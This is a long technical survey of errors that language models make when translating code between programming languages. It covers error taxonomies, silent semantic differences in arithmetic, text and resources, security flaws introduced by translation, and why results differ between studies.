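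GPT-4 had the highest average success rate, 47.3%, followed by StarCoder with 14.5%. The others ranged from 8.1% for CodeGen down to 2.1% for Vicuna. These averages weight the five datasets equally, so the 37 files from the two libraries make up two-fifths of each score. If every translation counts equally, GPT-4's success rate is 75% (4,639 of 6,197) and StarCoder's is about 29%.

### Symptoms and root causes

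A compilation, runtime or functional error is a symptom, which anyone can observe by compiling and running the translation. The root cause is the mistake in the code that produces the symptom. Across all seven models, 77.8% of failures were compilation errors, 8.4% runtime errors, 13.4% functional errors and 0.4% programs that never finished. The mix depends heavily on the target language. This table averages the results over the four source languages and leaves out the few programs that never finished:

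| Target language | Compilation errors | Runtime errors | Functional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 93% | 4% | 4% |
| C | 86% | Under 1% | 14% |
| Java | 77% | 12% | 10% |
| C++ | 76% | 3% | 20% |
| Python | 58% | 23% | 19% |

The same mistake can produce different symptoms in different languages. If a Python program reads past the end of a list, it stops with a runtime error. C doesn't check for this, so the program often continues with whatever value is in memory and prints a wrong result. This probably explains part of the difference in runtime errors between C and Python.

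Compilation errors can also have many causes. Pan and colleagues infer from the 77.8% figure that models have difficulty with syntax, but a compiler also rejects a program for a missing import, an unused variable in Go or an English sentence in the middle of the code. The figure is weak evidence about the best model, because GPT-4 produced fewer than 5% of all failures.

Some classifications combine symptoms and causes. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique*, Fan and colleagues use four categories: syntax, static semantic, runtime and logical errors. If a failure involves several errors, they count only the first applicable category in that list. This scheme is simple to use, but a developer can't tell from the label "runtime error" what to change.

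### How Pan and colleagues found the causes

Eight researchers and software engineers read GPT-4's failed translations, beginning with the CodeNet programs translated from Java to Python. Each person independently listed bug categories, and the group merged the lists. Two people then labelled the bugs in each of the other 30 settings and settled their disagreements. When a bug fitted no category, the whole team met, added a new category and relabelled the affected bugs.

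The result was 1,748 bugs in 1,558 failed translations. (The paper's introduction mentions 1,725 buggy translations, but 1,558 matches the success rates.) So at most 190 of the failures, or 12%, had more than one recorded bug. The true share may be higher, because a compilation error can hide other bugs.

Pan and colleagues did not measure how often the two labellers agreed before discussing a case. *Rectifier* (2024), a later study, offers some reassurance. It sorts 5,342 failures by four models into much the same groups, and its four annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

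These are the root causes of GPT-4's bugs:

| Group | Root cause | Share of all bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Language differences (30.5%) | Breaks a rule of the target language | 24.3% |
| | Uses a library function that behaves differently | 3.3% |
| | Copies something that exists only in the source language | 2.4% |
| | Uses the wrong operator | 0.6% |
| Dependencies and logic (24.2%) | Leaves out an import | 8.6% |
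| | Replaces a library call with code that behaves differently | 3.8% |
| | Adds logic that the source program doesn't have | 3.4% |
| | Removes logic | 3.3% |
| | Gets a loop or condition wrong | 2.6% |
| | Calls something that the translation never defines | 2.4% |
| Data (33.5%) | Reads the input incorrectly | 18.1% |
| | Chooses the wrong data type | 11.5% |
| | Formats the output differently | 3.9% |
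| Model-specific (6.6%) | Mixes explanations into the code, or exceeds the length limit | 6.6% |
| Other (5.1%) | Problems with the experiment, such as running out of memory | 5.1% |

The paper also gives percentages for each pair of languages, but not the number of bugs. The counts below come from converting those percentages to whole numbers, which add up to exactly 1,748.

### Rules of the target language

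The largest category, at 24.3%, consists of code that breaks a rule of the target language. The best-known example is Go's ban on unused imports and variables. programming.guide's *Go* shows how small the offence can be:

```go
package main

import (
    "fmt"
    "log"
)

func main() {
    fmt.Println("Hello")
}
```

The program never uses `log`, which Go treats as a compile error. Go's designers chose this rule to keep builds fast and programs clear, but it can make a faithful translation fail. If a Java program declares a variable and never uses it, copying the declaration into Go breaks the build, even though the logic is right.

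Translations into Go account for 29% of all bugs but 63% of the broken-rule bugs (268 of 424). Without translations into Go, broken-rule bugs fall from 24.3% to 12.6% of the total, so a team that never translates into Go would probably see quite a different mix of errors.

In 2026, Rabbi and colleagues found that unused imports and variables still often broke GPT-4o's translations into Go. These errors are usually trivial to fix because the compiler reports which import or variable is unused.

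Other languages have their own rules. Java requires all executable code to be inside a class. C++ requires a function to be declared before the first call to it, while Go allows the declaration to come later, so copying the order of functions from a Go program can break the C++ version. Names can clash too. GPT-4 translated a Python variable called `ll` into this line of C++:

```cpp
ll ll = -1e18 - 1;
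```

In C++, `ll` is an abbreviation for the type `long long` that contest programmers often define, and here it clashes with the variable's name. Pan and colleagues describe `ll` as a reserved word, but it is not a C++ keyword.

### Library functions without a match

In some translations, GPT-4 simply kept a function that the target language doesn't have. It translated a C++ line that calculates π into this Go code:

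```go
PI = atan2l(0, -1)
```

Go has no function called `atan2l`. In other cases, GPT-4 chose a real function that does a different job. Ibrahimzada (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Code Translation and Validation*, a dissertation that includes the study, gives an example with Python's `accumulate`, which returns a list of running results. The Java translation ends like this:

```java
int[] cumsum = IntStream.concat(...).reduce(count).getAsInt();
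```

`reduce` combines all the numbers into one, so the running results are lost. As printed, the line doesn't compile because it assigns a single number to an array. The root cause is a misunderstanding of what the function does, although it looks like a simple type error.

Sometimes the target language has no suitable function. Rabbi and colleagues mention Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code and has no built-in counterpart in Java or C++. Models often try to write their own version, which tends to be incomplete and may crash.

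### Reading input

Incorrect input parsing accounts for 18.1% of the bugs, more than any other category except broken language rules. It is especially common in translations into Python, where it causes 130 of 312 bugs, or 42%. One likely reason is that C and Python divide up input differently. Suppose a C program reads two numbers:

```c
scanf("%d", &a);
scanf("%d", &b);
```

A line-by-line translation into Python would be:

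```python
a = int(input())
b = int(input())
```

Both programs work if the two numbers are on separate lines. If the input has `3 5` on one line, the C program reads 3 and then 5, because `scanf` skips both spaces and line breaks. Python's `input()` returns the whole line, so the Python program crashes when it tries to convert "3 5" into a single number.

Parsing bugs make up a high share largely because of the datasets. CodeNet and AVATAR consist of contest programs, which read their data as text from standard input, and their translations account for about 315 of the 316 parsing bugs. EvalPlus passes values directly to a function, and only one of its 34 failed translations had a parsing bug. Commons CLI and Click had none.

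Data-related bugs are the largest group in the study only because of these contest programs. Without input-parsing bugs, the data group falls from 33.5% to 19%, and language differences become the largest group at 37%.

Contest programs also make small differences in output matter. This Java code prints the letter H followed immediately by a number, such as H31:

```java
System.out.print("H");
System.out.println(Y - 1988);
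```

GPT-4 translated the code into Python as `print("H", Y - 1988)`. The calculation is right, but `print` puts a space between its arguments, so the output is "H 31" instead of "H31".

### Data types and imports

Wrong data types cause 11.5% of the bugs, mostly when the target language requires types that the source program doesn't state. They account for 16% of the bugs in translations from Python and 3% in translations into Python.

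Some types also have no obvious equivalent. A constant in Commons CLI holds the Java type for an array of files. GPT-4 translated it as `List[os.path]`, but `os.path` is a Python module for handling file paths, so it can't be the type of a list's elements. Other types have similar names but hold different ranges of numbers, which can change a result without causing a crash.

Missing imports make up 8.6% of the bugs, and two-thirds of these errors (101 of 151) are in translations from Python into C++ or Java. Python programs can use lists, dictionaries and sorting without importing anything. The C++ or Java version usually needs several imports that have no counterpart in the source program, so translating line by line doesn't produce them.

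The table shows how much the main causes vary between language pairs:

| Translation | Bugs | Broken language rules | Missing imports | Wrong data types | Input parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to Go | 55 | 78.2% | 0% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| Java to Go | 172 | 55.8% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Python to C++ | 172 | 5.8% | 32.0% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Python to Java | 205 | 11.2% | 22.4% | 21.5% | 10.2% |
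| Java to Python | 174 | 4.6% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 32.2% |
| C++ to Python | 53 | 11.3% | 0% | 1.9% | 60.4% |

Some language pairs have too few bugs for their percentages to mean much. C to C++, for example, has only 13, so each bug accounts for almost eight percentage points.

### Changes to the logic

GPT-4 seldom got the program's own logic wrong. Incorrect loops and conditions, added logic and removed logic together make up 9.3% of the bugs. One example is a Java loop that adds up part of an array:

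```java
for (int i = 0; i <= 200010 - k - 1; i++) ans += x[i];
```

GPT-4 replaced it with a Python slice:

```python
ans = sum(x[:200010 - k - 1])
```

The Java loop includes the element at position 200010 − k − 1 because its condition uses `<=`. A Python slice stops just before its upper limit, so the translation leaves out the last element.

In other cases, the translation left out part of the program. The Go translation of one C++ program called the function `solve()` but left out its definition. Several translations dropped lines such as `#define MAX 101`, which sets a constant in C. GPT-4 also added things, as when a C program initially set the variable `max` to −1 but the Python version set it to the largest value in a list.

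### One failure from symptom to root cause

Pan and colleagues give an example that shows how far apart a symptom and its cause can be. A Python program reads a number N and two lists, A and B. These are the relevant lines, slightly simplified:

```python
N = int(input())
A = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
...
d = min(A[i+1], B[i])
```

The test input is:

```
2
3 5 2
4 5
```

GPT-4's translation into C contains:

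```c
for (int i = 0; i < N; i++) {
    scanf("%d", &A[i]);
}
A[N] = 0;
...
d = A[i+1] < B[i] ? A[i+1] : B[i];
```

The translation compiles, runs to the end and prints a wrong number, so the symptom is a functional error. To find the cause, we can work backwards:

1. The last line picks the smaller of two numbers, just as `min` does in Python. It is correct.
2. When `i` is 1, that line uses `A[2]`. In Python its value is 2, but in C it is 0, so `d` comes out as 0.
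3. `A[2]` is 0 because the loop reads only N numbers, which is two. The line in the input has three, and the translation fills the last place with a zero.

The root cause is incorrect input parsing. A programmer would repair it by changing `i < N` to `i <= N` and deleting `A[N] = 0`.

The unread 2 may also end up in B. If the C program fills B with a similar loop, `scanf` continues where it stopped, so B starts with 2 instead of 4.

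The mistake is understandable because the Python program doesn't specify how many numbers A contains; `input().split()` takes everything on the line. The C version needs an exact count, which can be inferred from the expression `A[i+1]` much further down. If a Python translation had contained the same mistake and stored only two numbers in A, reading `A[2]` would have caused a runtime error, a different symptom of the same root cause.

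### Comparison with rule-based tools

Pan and colleagues also ran three rule-based translators on some of the same programs to find out which mistakes are peculiar to language models. From C to Go, a tool called CxGo successfully translated 62.3% of programs, and GPT-4 translated 72.5%. Unused imports, unused variables and other violations of Go's rules made up 71.8% of GPT-4's bugs. CxGo's most common bugs were in input parsing and in replacements for library calls, at 26.7% each, often because it replaced `scanf` with a call to its own library.

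From C to Rust, the rule-based tool C2Rust succeeded on 95% of programs, compared with 61% for GPT-4. However, all of C2Rust's translations contained code marked `unsafe`, which switches off some of Rust's protections against memory errors, while only three of GPT-4's did. Without further work, C2Rust's output would therefore provide little of the safety that people move to Rust for. The third tool, JavaToCSharp, produced no C# code that compiled, and its developers confirmed that they had not built it for complete migrations.

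### What went wrong in the two real projects

For Commons CLI and Click, Pan and colleagues removed the comments and had the models translate the projects piece by piece. The only successes were three Commons CLI files translated by GPT-4: an exception class with one method, an interface with two method declarations and a utility class with two simple methods. These three files compiled, but the translated projects never reached the point where their tests could run.

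Method overloading was one source of trouble. Java allows several methods with the same name if their parameters differ, and Commons CLI uses this often. The conference slides by Pan and colleagues show three versions of a Java method called `addOption`. GPT-4 gave each one a different name in Python:

| What the Java version takes | Name in Python |
|---|---|
| An `Option` object | `add_option` |
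| A name, a description and whether the option needs an argument | `add_option_arg` |
| A name and a description | `add_option_desc` |

The new names are reasonable, but calls in other files must use them too. In another class, GPT-4 kept the same name for two methods, `has_arg()` and `has_arg(has_arg)`. Python keeps only the last definition, so any call to the first version fails.

Click caused different problems. It uses decorators, Python annotations that add behaviour to a function. One of them, `@contextmanager`, makes sure a program releases resources, such as open files, after using them. Java has no decorators of this kind, so the translator has to arrange this another way. The study also found incorrect exception handling and broken inheritance, where a class lost behaviour or data it should have received from its parent.

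The mix of bugs was very different from that in the benchmarks. Model-specific problems were the most common (29.4%), followed by missing imports (27.4%) and removed logic (15.7%). These percentages are consistent with a total of only 51 bugs, so they are a rough guide. In nine cases, all from Click, GPT-4's output included an explanation that the translation was infeasible or far from trivial.

Many of these failures probably occurred because GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens, including both the prompt and the answer. Click's largest file has 2,436 lines of code, which would exceed that limit even at four tokens per line. The results were worse for Click than for Commons CLI, whose largest file has 358 lines, but the projects also differ in language and design, so length may not be the only reason.

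Newer systems do much better on real projects. Ibrahimzada reports that ReCodeAgent's translations of 118 real projects passed 86.5% of their tests.

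## Which errors compile and run but change what the program does?

A translation can look almost identical to its source and still behave differently, because two languages can give the same text different meanings. This line converts an hour to a time zone eight hours behind:

```
hour = (hour - 8) % 24
```

The expression `(hour - 8) % 24`, which finds the time eight hours earlier on a 24-hour clock, is valid in both Python and Java. If the hour is 20, both languages give 12. If the hour is 3, Python correctly gives 19, but Java gives −5. The Java version compiles, doesn't crash, and passes every test that uses an hour from 8 to 23.

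### Whole numbers

The cause is the rounding difference that also affected the averaging function. Python's `//` rounds down, while Java rounds towards zero, according to the specification text in Microsoft's *Division Operator /*. Remainders differ as a result. In Python, they take the sign of the divisor, according to *Binary arithmetic operations* in the official Python reference.

| Calculation | Python | Java |
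|---|---|---|
| −7 divided by 2 | −4 | −3 |
| −7 divided by 3 | −3 | −2 |
| Remainder of −7 divided by 3 | 2 | −1 |

Each language's quotient and remainder are consistent, since 3 × −3 + 2 and 3 × −2 − 1 both equal −7. C, C++, Go and Rust follow the same rule as Java. A test exposes the difference only if exactly one of the two operands is negative and the division leaves a remainder.

Pan and colleagues suggest that Java code can reproduce Python's `//` by calling `Math.floor()` after the division. This doesn't work for integers, because Java has already rounded `-7 / 2` to −3 before `Math.floor()` receives it, and rounding −3 down leaves −3. `Math.floorDiv(-7, 2)` correctly gives −4, and for remainders, `Math.floorMod(-7, 3)` gives 2. The documentation quoted in OpenJDK's *Javadoc of floorDiv() and floorMod() families is inaccurate in some places* has a similar example, in which `floorDiv(-4,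 3)` is −2 while `-4 / 3` is −1.

Integer size is another source of silent errors. Python integers have no size limit, but a Java `int` has 32 bits and wraps around when a result doesn't fit. A Java factorial function that uses `int` is correct up to 12!, which is 479,001,600. For 13!, the correct value is 6,227,020,800, but Java returns that number minus 2³², or 1,932,053,504. This result is positive and looks plausible, so a test needs to include n = 13 or higher to catch the error. With a 64-bit `long`, the first wrong value is at n = 21.

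The same overflow can crash a program in one language and go unnoticed in another. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation rather than translation, recorded more overflow crashes in Rust because Rust programs stop on overflow in debug mode, while C, C++ and Java programs typically continue with a wrong number. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), another study of generated code, warns that attackers can exploit such errors.

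Arithmetic on small integer types can go wrong even when the final result fits in its type. In one of the faulty Rust files that Hassnain examined, the C original packs four bytes into a 32-bit number by shifting them 0, 8, 16 and 24 places. C widens each byte before shifting it, but the Rust version shifts while the value still has only eight bits. The operation it uses treats a shift of 8, 16 or 24 as no shift at all, so the function just adds the bytes. For 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C function returns 775,475,992 and the Rust one returns 337. Any test with a non-zero byte after the first would reveal the error.

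COBOL programs often rely on the size of a field. If a field holds two digits and the program stores 105 in it, COBOL keeps 05, while a plain Python variable keeps 105. A test reveals this difference only if it stores a value too large for the field.

### Rounding and precision

Rounding functions agree on most numbers and differ only on exact halves:

| Input | Python `round` | C `round` | Java `Math.round` |
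|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| −1.5 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| −2.5 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

Python's rounding function rounds halves to the nearest even number, C's rounds them away from zero, and Java's rounds them up. Rabbi and colleagues write that C, C++ and Java typically round away from zero, but Java does so only for positive halves. Testing 2.5 and −1.5 is enough to tell the three functions apart.

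*ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Fortran-to-Python translation, reports an error caused by different rounding rules. Fortran's `ANINT` rounds halves away from zero, while `np.round`, from the Python library NumPy, rounds them to the nearest even integer. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for modelling materials, replacing `ANINT` with `np.round` changed all three components of a dipole from −4 to 4.

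Dai and colleagues also had two versions of Claude translate 50 snippets containing `ANINT` or the related `NINT`, six times each. On average, Opus 4.6 got 46.5 wrong and the newer Opus 5.5 got 34.5. Every snippet contained one of the two functions, so these figures don't apply to Fortran in general, but they show that a much better model can keep making the same specific mistake. Opus 5.5 sometimes wrote `math.floor(x+0.5)` instead, which fails for numbers just below 0.5 and gives −2 for −2.5, where Fortran gives −3.

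Fortran and Python also compute some powers differently. In Fortran, 2 to the power −1 is 0 if both numbers are integers, while Python gives 0.5. Opus 5.5 kept Python's behavior even though Dai and colleagues let it run and repair its code. A test needs a negative exponent to catch this error.

A translation can easily lose precision when types have similar names. Python's `float` has 64 bits, but Java's `float` and `Float` have 32, so the closest match in Java is `double`. A Python `float` stores 16,777,217 exactly, but a Java `float` rounds it to 16,777,216. Pan and colleagues found a translation with this mistake that failed only because the test used a very large number.

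### Text

Languages also disagree on how long a piece of text is:

| Text | Python `len` | Java `length()` | Go `len` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `café` | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| `cat😀` | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Python measures strings in Unicode code points, Java in 16-bit units and Go in bytes. Taking the first four units of "café" returns the whole word in Python, but a Go translation that does the same cuts the "é" in half. An accented letter is enough to make Python and Go differ, while Python and Java differ only on characters outside Unicode's first 65,536 code points, such as most emoji.

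Translated code can also behave differently when a position is negative. In both Java and Python, a search can return −1 when it finds nothing. If a Java program then tries to read the character at position −1, it stops with an error. The Python version reads the last character and continues. A test can expose this difference only if it includes text that doesn't contain the search term.

Functions that match patterns may differ in how much of the text they check. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* gives an example with identifiers made of two capital letters and four digits. The C++ program uses `regex_match`, which requires the whole string to fit the pattern. StarCoder2-15B translated it into Java with `find()`, which accepts a match anywhere, and dropped the markers for the start and end of the string. Tests with valid identifiers such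 as "AB1234" can't reveal the bug because both versions accept them, but only the Java version accepts "XAB12345".

Reading numbers from text caused about half of the 57 defects that Hassnain found in translations by ACTOR, a C-to-Rust system. When reading an integer, C's `scanf` reads " 12" as 12 and takes the 3 from "3.14", while Rust's `parse` rejects both. Other translations crashed on input that was not valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. These crashes are easy to notice, but ordinary test files seldom contain such input.

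### Errors, shared data and open files

Some differences never appear in the value that a function normally returns. This Python code uses 0 as a fallback when there have been no attempts:

```python
try:
    rate = hits / tries
except ZeroDivisionError:
    rate = 0.0
```

A close Java translation is:

```java
try {
    rate = (double) hits / tries;
} catch (ArithmeticException e) {
    rate = 0.0;
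}
```

Java throws an exception for integer division by zero, but not for floating-point division by zero. With 0 tries, the Java version sets `rate` to infinity if there are 3 hits and to "not a number" if there are 0, so the fallback never runs. A test can reveal this error only if `tries` is zero.

Pan and colleagues' example of a read-only list comes from the Commons CLI library. The Java method returns `Collections.unmodifiableList(requiredOpts)`, so a caller that tries to change the list gets an error. GPT-4's Python version returns `self.required_opts`, the object's own list. The contents are the same, but a caller can now add or delete required options by accident. A test would detect the difference only if it tried to change the returned list, which few tests of a simple getter would do.

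Errors in releasing resources are just as easy to miss. Python's `with open(path) as f:` closes the file even if an exception occurs. If the Java version calls `close()` on the last line, an earlier exception skips that call and leaves the file open. Java's `try`-with-resources statement avoids this. The faulty translation produces the same output as the original on every successful run, so a test has to trigger an exception partway through and then check whether the file is closed.

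Two more examples depend on what runs next:

- In C, a `switch` case continues into the next case unless the programmer adds `break`, but a Rust `match` does not. *RustAssure* reports a bug from this difference. The test input has to select a case without a `break`.
- A Fortran local variable with an initial value in its declaration keeps its latest value between calls. Dai and colleagues found a Python version that reset it each time. The first call is correct, so a test has to call the function at least twice.

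### How often silent errors occur

Error taxonomies based on failed tests can't answer this question, because they count a silent error only if a test exposes it. Wrong operators, for example, made up 0.6% of the bugs in Pan and colleagues' study. Their example translates Python's `i // 10` to `i / 10` in Java, which gives a different result only when `i` is negative and not a multiple of 10.

Hassnain's re-test of released C-to-Rust translations comes closer, because it looked for new inputs. Of the 160 defects, 130 produced wrong output and 30 caused crashes. The share of translations with a defect varied widely:

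| System | Translations tested | With a defect |
|---|---|---|
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 (24%) |
| VERT | 305 | 48 (16%) |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 (9%) |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 (2%) |

The systems translated different programs, so the table doesn't rank them. FLOURINE's six are the rejected attempts mentioned earlier.

A solver can search for differences in behavior between a program and its translation without anyone choosing test inputs. In *IRONPROOF*, Blain (2026) used a solver to check Claude Opus 4.7's translations of 586 COBOL programs into Python. Blain's company develops the checking tool.

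| Programs | Proved equivalent | Difference found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 written independently | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| 492 others, almost all written or generated by Blain | 480 | 8 | 4 |

On the independent programs, the solver found a difference in 32% of the translations. The rate for all 586 translations is 6.5%, because most of Blain's own programs consist of simple arithmetic and conditions. Of the 38 faulty translations, 21 had a wrong starting value or counter, 10 had a wrong condition, and 7 had an arithmetic or type error.

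Blain illustrates the conditions with a hand-written tax calculator in which `<=` has become `<`. The COBOL and Python versions give different results only when an income falls exactly on the boundary between two tax bands. For an income of 191,950, the COBOL program calculates a tax of 46,068 and the Python program calculates 61,424.

These rates could be too high or too low. The solver treats numbers as exact and unlimited, so it misses errors caused by COBOL's rounding and field sizes. Blain separately ran 49 independent programs whose rule-based translations the tool had proved equivalent. For 24 of them, the results from GnuCOBOL, an open-source COBOL compiler, disagreed with the proof on at least one variable, mostly because of field sizes. If the solver's model of COBOL is wrong that often, some of the 30 differences may not be real either.

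### Security flaws

A translation can also keep a program's normal behaviour while removing its protection against attack. Suppose a Java program looks up a user with a prepared statement, which sends the name to the database separately from the query. *When Code Crosses Borders* found Python translations that joined the name to the query instead, roughly like this:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
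```

Both versions return the same rows for the name Smith, but if an attacker enters `' OR '1'='1`, the Python version returns every user. To expose the difference, a test needs a name containing a quotation mark, such as O'Brien, which would break the Python query.

*When Code Crosses Borders* measured how often translation causes security flaws. It used 720 files, most of them from real projects with known vulnerabilities. Of the 720, 480 contained the fix and 240 were still vulnerable. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 produced 6,000 translations, and security researchers judged the translations by reading the code.

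| Translation | Fixed files that became vulnerable | Vulnerable files that stayed vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 42.6% | 69.3% |
| PHP to Python | 41.5% | 75.7% |
| Java to Go | 38.5% | 65.7% |
| PHP to Go | 37.6% | 72.7% |
| C or C++ to Rust | 18.2% | 54.5% |
| All | 36.9% | 65.4% |

The 36.9% corresponds to 1,549 of the 4,200 translations of fixed files. The rate ranged from 28.6% for Qwen2.5-Max to 45.0% for GPT-4o mini. The most common causes were lost or altered checks on input (34.9%) and wrong or missing security functions (32.7%). Another 17.8% involved missing protection for output or private data.

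Every file in the study is security-sensitive, so the rate for ordinary code is probably much lower. Not all the flaws are silent, since only 63.3% of all translations preserved the program's function.

*SoK* (2025), a study of security across several uses of AI for code, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Six models translated 199 short programs from Python, JavaScript and C into five languages. The average share of vulnerable programs fell from 76.2% to 65.0%. Claude 4 judged the translations, and it rated 80.3% of the originals as vulnerable, so the like-for-like fall is about 15 points. (The paper describes 143 of the originals as secure and 56 as insecure, which doesn't fit a rate of 76.2%. The two labels are probably swapped.)

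The two results are compatible because translation both adds and removes flaws. Suppose the overall rates from *When Code Crosses Borders* apply, so that 65.4% of vulnerable programs stay vulnerable and 36.9% of the others become vulnerable. If 76.2% of a collection's programs were vulnerable before translation, about 59% would be vulnerable afterward (0.762 × 65.4% + 0.238 × 36.9%). If only 10% were vulnerable before, the share would rise to about 40%. Translation is therefore a greater security risk for a team with well-maintained code.

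The changes also depend on the target language. In *SoK*, translating into C tended to add memory errors, while translating from C to Python removed integer overflows because Python's integers can't overflow. Models also replaced weak random number generators in Python programs with secure ones. The last two changes make the translation behave somewhat differently from its source, but they improve the program.

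Developers cannot reliably find the remaining flaws by reading the code. *When Code Crosses Borders* asked 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in eight translations, and their average accuracy was 49.6%. If the questions were yes-or-no, that is no better than guessing. Senior developers reached 67.2%, but took 639 seconds on average, compared with 245 for juniors.

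## Why do error counts differ between studies, and which errors persist?

Studies differ on which translation errors are most common. Pan and colleagues found mainly broken language rules and data errors in GPT-4's translations. In *Rectifier*, the most common type of error depends on the model. Fan and colleagues labelled samples of failures from 11 translation methods, while Kowalczuk and colleagues sorted every failure automatically by symptom.

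Two other studies chose less common target languages. *A Pilot Study on LLM-Based Agentic Translation from Android to iOS* (Zeng, Shahandashti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to convert five Android apps from Java to Swift, the main language for iPhone apps. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS.

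| Study | Models | Languages | What it counts | Categories | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4 | C, C++, Go, Java, Python | 1,748 bugs in 1,558 failed translations | 15 | Broken language rules, 24.3% |
| *Rectifier* | ChatGPT, StarCoder, CodeGen, CodeLlama | C++, Java, Python | 5,342 failed translations | 7 | Data errors for ChatGPT, 43.9%; syntactic differences for CodeGen, 30.1% |
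| Fan and colleagues | 11 methods, old and new | C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Python | 570 failed functions, 150 failed classes | 4 | Static semantic errors, 49.4% in functions and 70.7% in classes |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Eight open models | From Go, Java and Python into those three, C# and Rust | All failed translations | 3 | Compilation errors for seven of the eight models |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Java to Swift | 380 sampled issues | 10 | Internal reference mismatches, 23.95% |
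| Cheng and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5 | Python to Cangjie | 5,469 failed translations | 7 | Foreign syntax, 58.7% |

A static semantic error is a mistake in grammatically correct code that a compiler can find, such as a wrong type or an undefined name. Foreign syntax is code that would be valid in another language, such as a Python-style `for i in range(n)` in a Cangjie program.

### How the categories match up

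The table below matches the categories by their definitions. The fit is often rough.

| Mistake | Pan and colleagues | *Rectifier* | Fan and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the grammar | Language differences | Syntactic difference | Syntax | Syntax error | Foreign syntax |
| Leaves out an import or definition | Dependencies and logic | Dependency | Static semantic | Internal reference mismatch | API or library |
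| Calls the wrong library function | Language differences | Semantic difference | Static semantic or logical | Framework or API difference | API or library |
| Chooses the wrong type | Data | Data | Static semantic | No clear match | Type or mutability |
| Reads input incorrectly | Data | Data | Runtime or logical | No clear match | Runtime or logic |
| Gets a loop or condition wrong | Dependencies and logic | Logic | Logical | No clear match | Logic |

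Some error categories combine mistakes a compiler reports with mistakes only a test can reveal. The data category in the first two studies includes both wrong types and misread input, and Pan and colleagues' category for dependencies and logic includes both missing imports and wrong loops. The share of errors in either category is therefore a poor measure of how many a compiler would catch.

Zeng and colleagues' largest error category, internal reference mismatch, hardly exists in single-file benchmarks. It covers references to a class, method or constant that the translated project doesn't contain, such as when a translated test creates a `MockHandler` but no Swift file defines one. Their second-largest category, incomplete translation (16.58%), covers code that still relies on Android concepts such as `Intent`, which iOS doesn't have. Zeng and colleagues also count style problems (13.42%)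 and inefficient code, which the other studies wouldn't treat as failures.

Categories can overlap within a single study too. One of CodeLlama's Python translations keeps looping after its counter has passed the limit, because changing the counter inside a Python `for` loop doesn't affect the next iteration. *Rectifier* classifies this as a semantic difference between languages, but its definition of logic errors includes wrong loop boundaries, so another rater could reasonably have chosen that category.

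### Languages, tests and models

Part of the disagreement between Pan and colleagues and *Rectifier* comes from the choice of languages. Both use CodeNet and AVATAR, but *Rectifier* leaves out C and Go. Pan and colleagues' results for the other three languages can be recovered from their percentages for each language pair, which gives 711 bugs:

| Kind of error | GPT-4, all five languages | GPT-4, only C++, Java and Python | ChatGPT, the same three |
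|---|---|---|---|
| Language differences, including replaced library calls | 34.3% | 19.8% | 25.6% |
| Missing imports and definitions | 11.0% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Logic | 9.3% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Data | 33.5% | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| Model-specific and other | 11.7% | 14.2% | 5.6% |

Excluding C and Go lowers the share of GPT-4's bugs that break language rules from 24.3% to 8.0%. It also brings the shares for data errors and missing imports closer to ChatGPT's. The remaining gap isn't surprising, since the models and raters differ and Pan and colleagues also included EvalPlus and two real projects.

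The types of errors a model makes also depend on the target language. Kowalczuk and colleagues report that 34.2% of Codestral's translations into Go failed to compile, compared with under 4% of those into Java. Almost none of its translations into Python failed to compile, but 31.6% ended in a runtime error.

More tests per program can increase the share of failures that are wrong outputs. Wrong outputs made up 17% of Codestral's failures on CodeNet, which has one test per program, and 27% on AVATAR, which has many. AVATAR's programs are probably also harder, but compilation errors were only about 50% higher there, while wrong outputs doubled.

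A benchmark's design can make one kind of error more common, as TransLibEval's does with library errors. In Fan and colleagues' study, static semantic errors are much more common in classes than in functions. The most common static semantic errors are violations of a function's signature, and a class has more signatures for a model to keep consistent.

The strength of the model matters in a way that is easy to misread. In *Rectifier*, CodeGen and ChatGPT attempted the same 2,198 translations. These are their failures, with counts calculated from the published shares:

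| Kind of error | CodeGen | ChatGPT | Change in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-specific, such as output that isn't code | 326 (16.5%) | 6 (0.7%) | −98% |
| Syntactic differences | 595 (30.1%) | 197 (24.4%) | −67% |
| Logic | 168 (8.5%) | 65 (8.0%) | −61% |
| Dependencies | About 300 (15.2%) | 136 (16.8%) | −55% |
| Data | 461 (23.3%) | 355 (43.9%) | −23% |
| All failures, including other kinds | 1,977 | 809 | −59% |

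ChatGPT makes 106 fewer data errors, but their share of failures nearly doubles, only because the other errors fall faster. The higher share doesn't mean that ChatGPT is worse at handling data.

### Counting and labelling

A study can count every bug or give each failed program one label. Suppose ten translations all lack an import and five of them also have a wrong loop. Counting every bug gives ten missing imports and five wrong loops, so loops make up a third of the errors. Counting only each program's first failure gives ten missing imports and no wrong loops. Pan and colleagues count every bug, while Fan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues give each failure a single label, so earlier errors hide later ones.

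Some counts exclude errors of meaning. *Unreliable in Practice?*, the study of generated code, analyses only compilation and runtime errors, 86,726 in total, so a program that runs but prints the wrong answer isn't counted.

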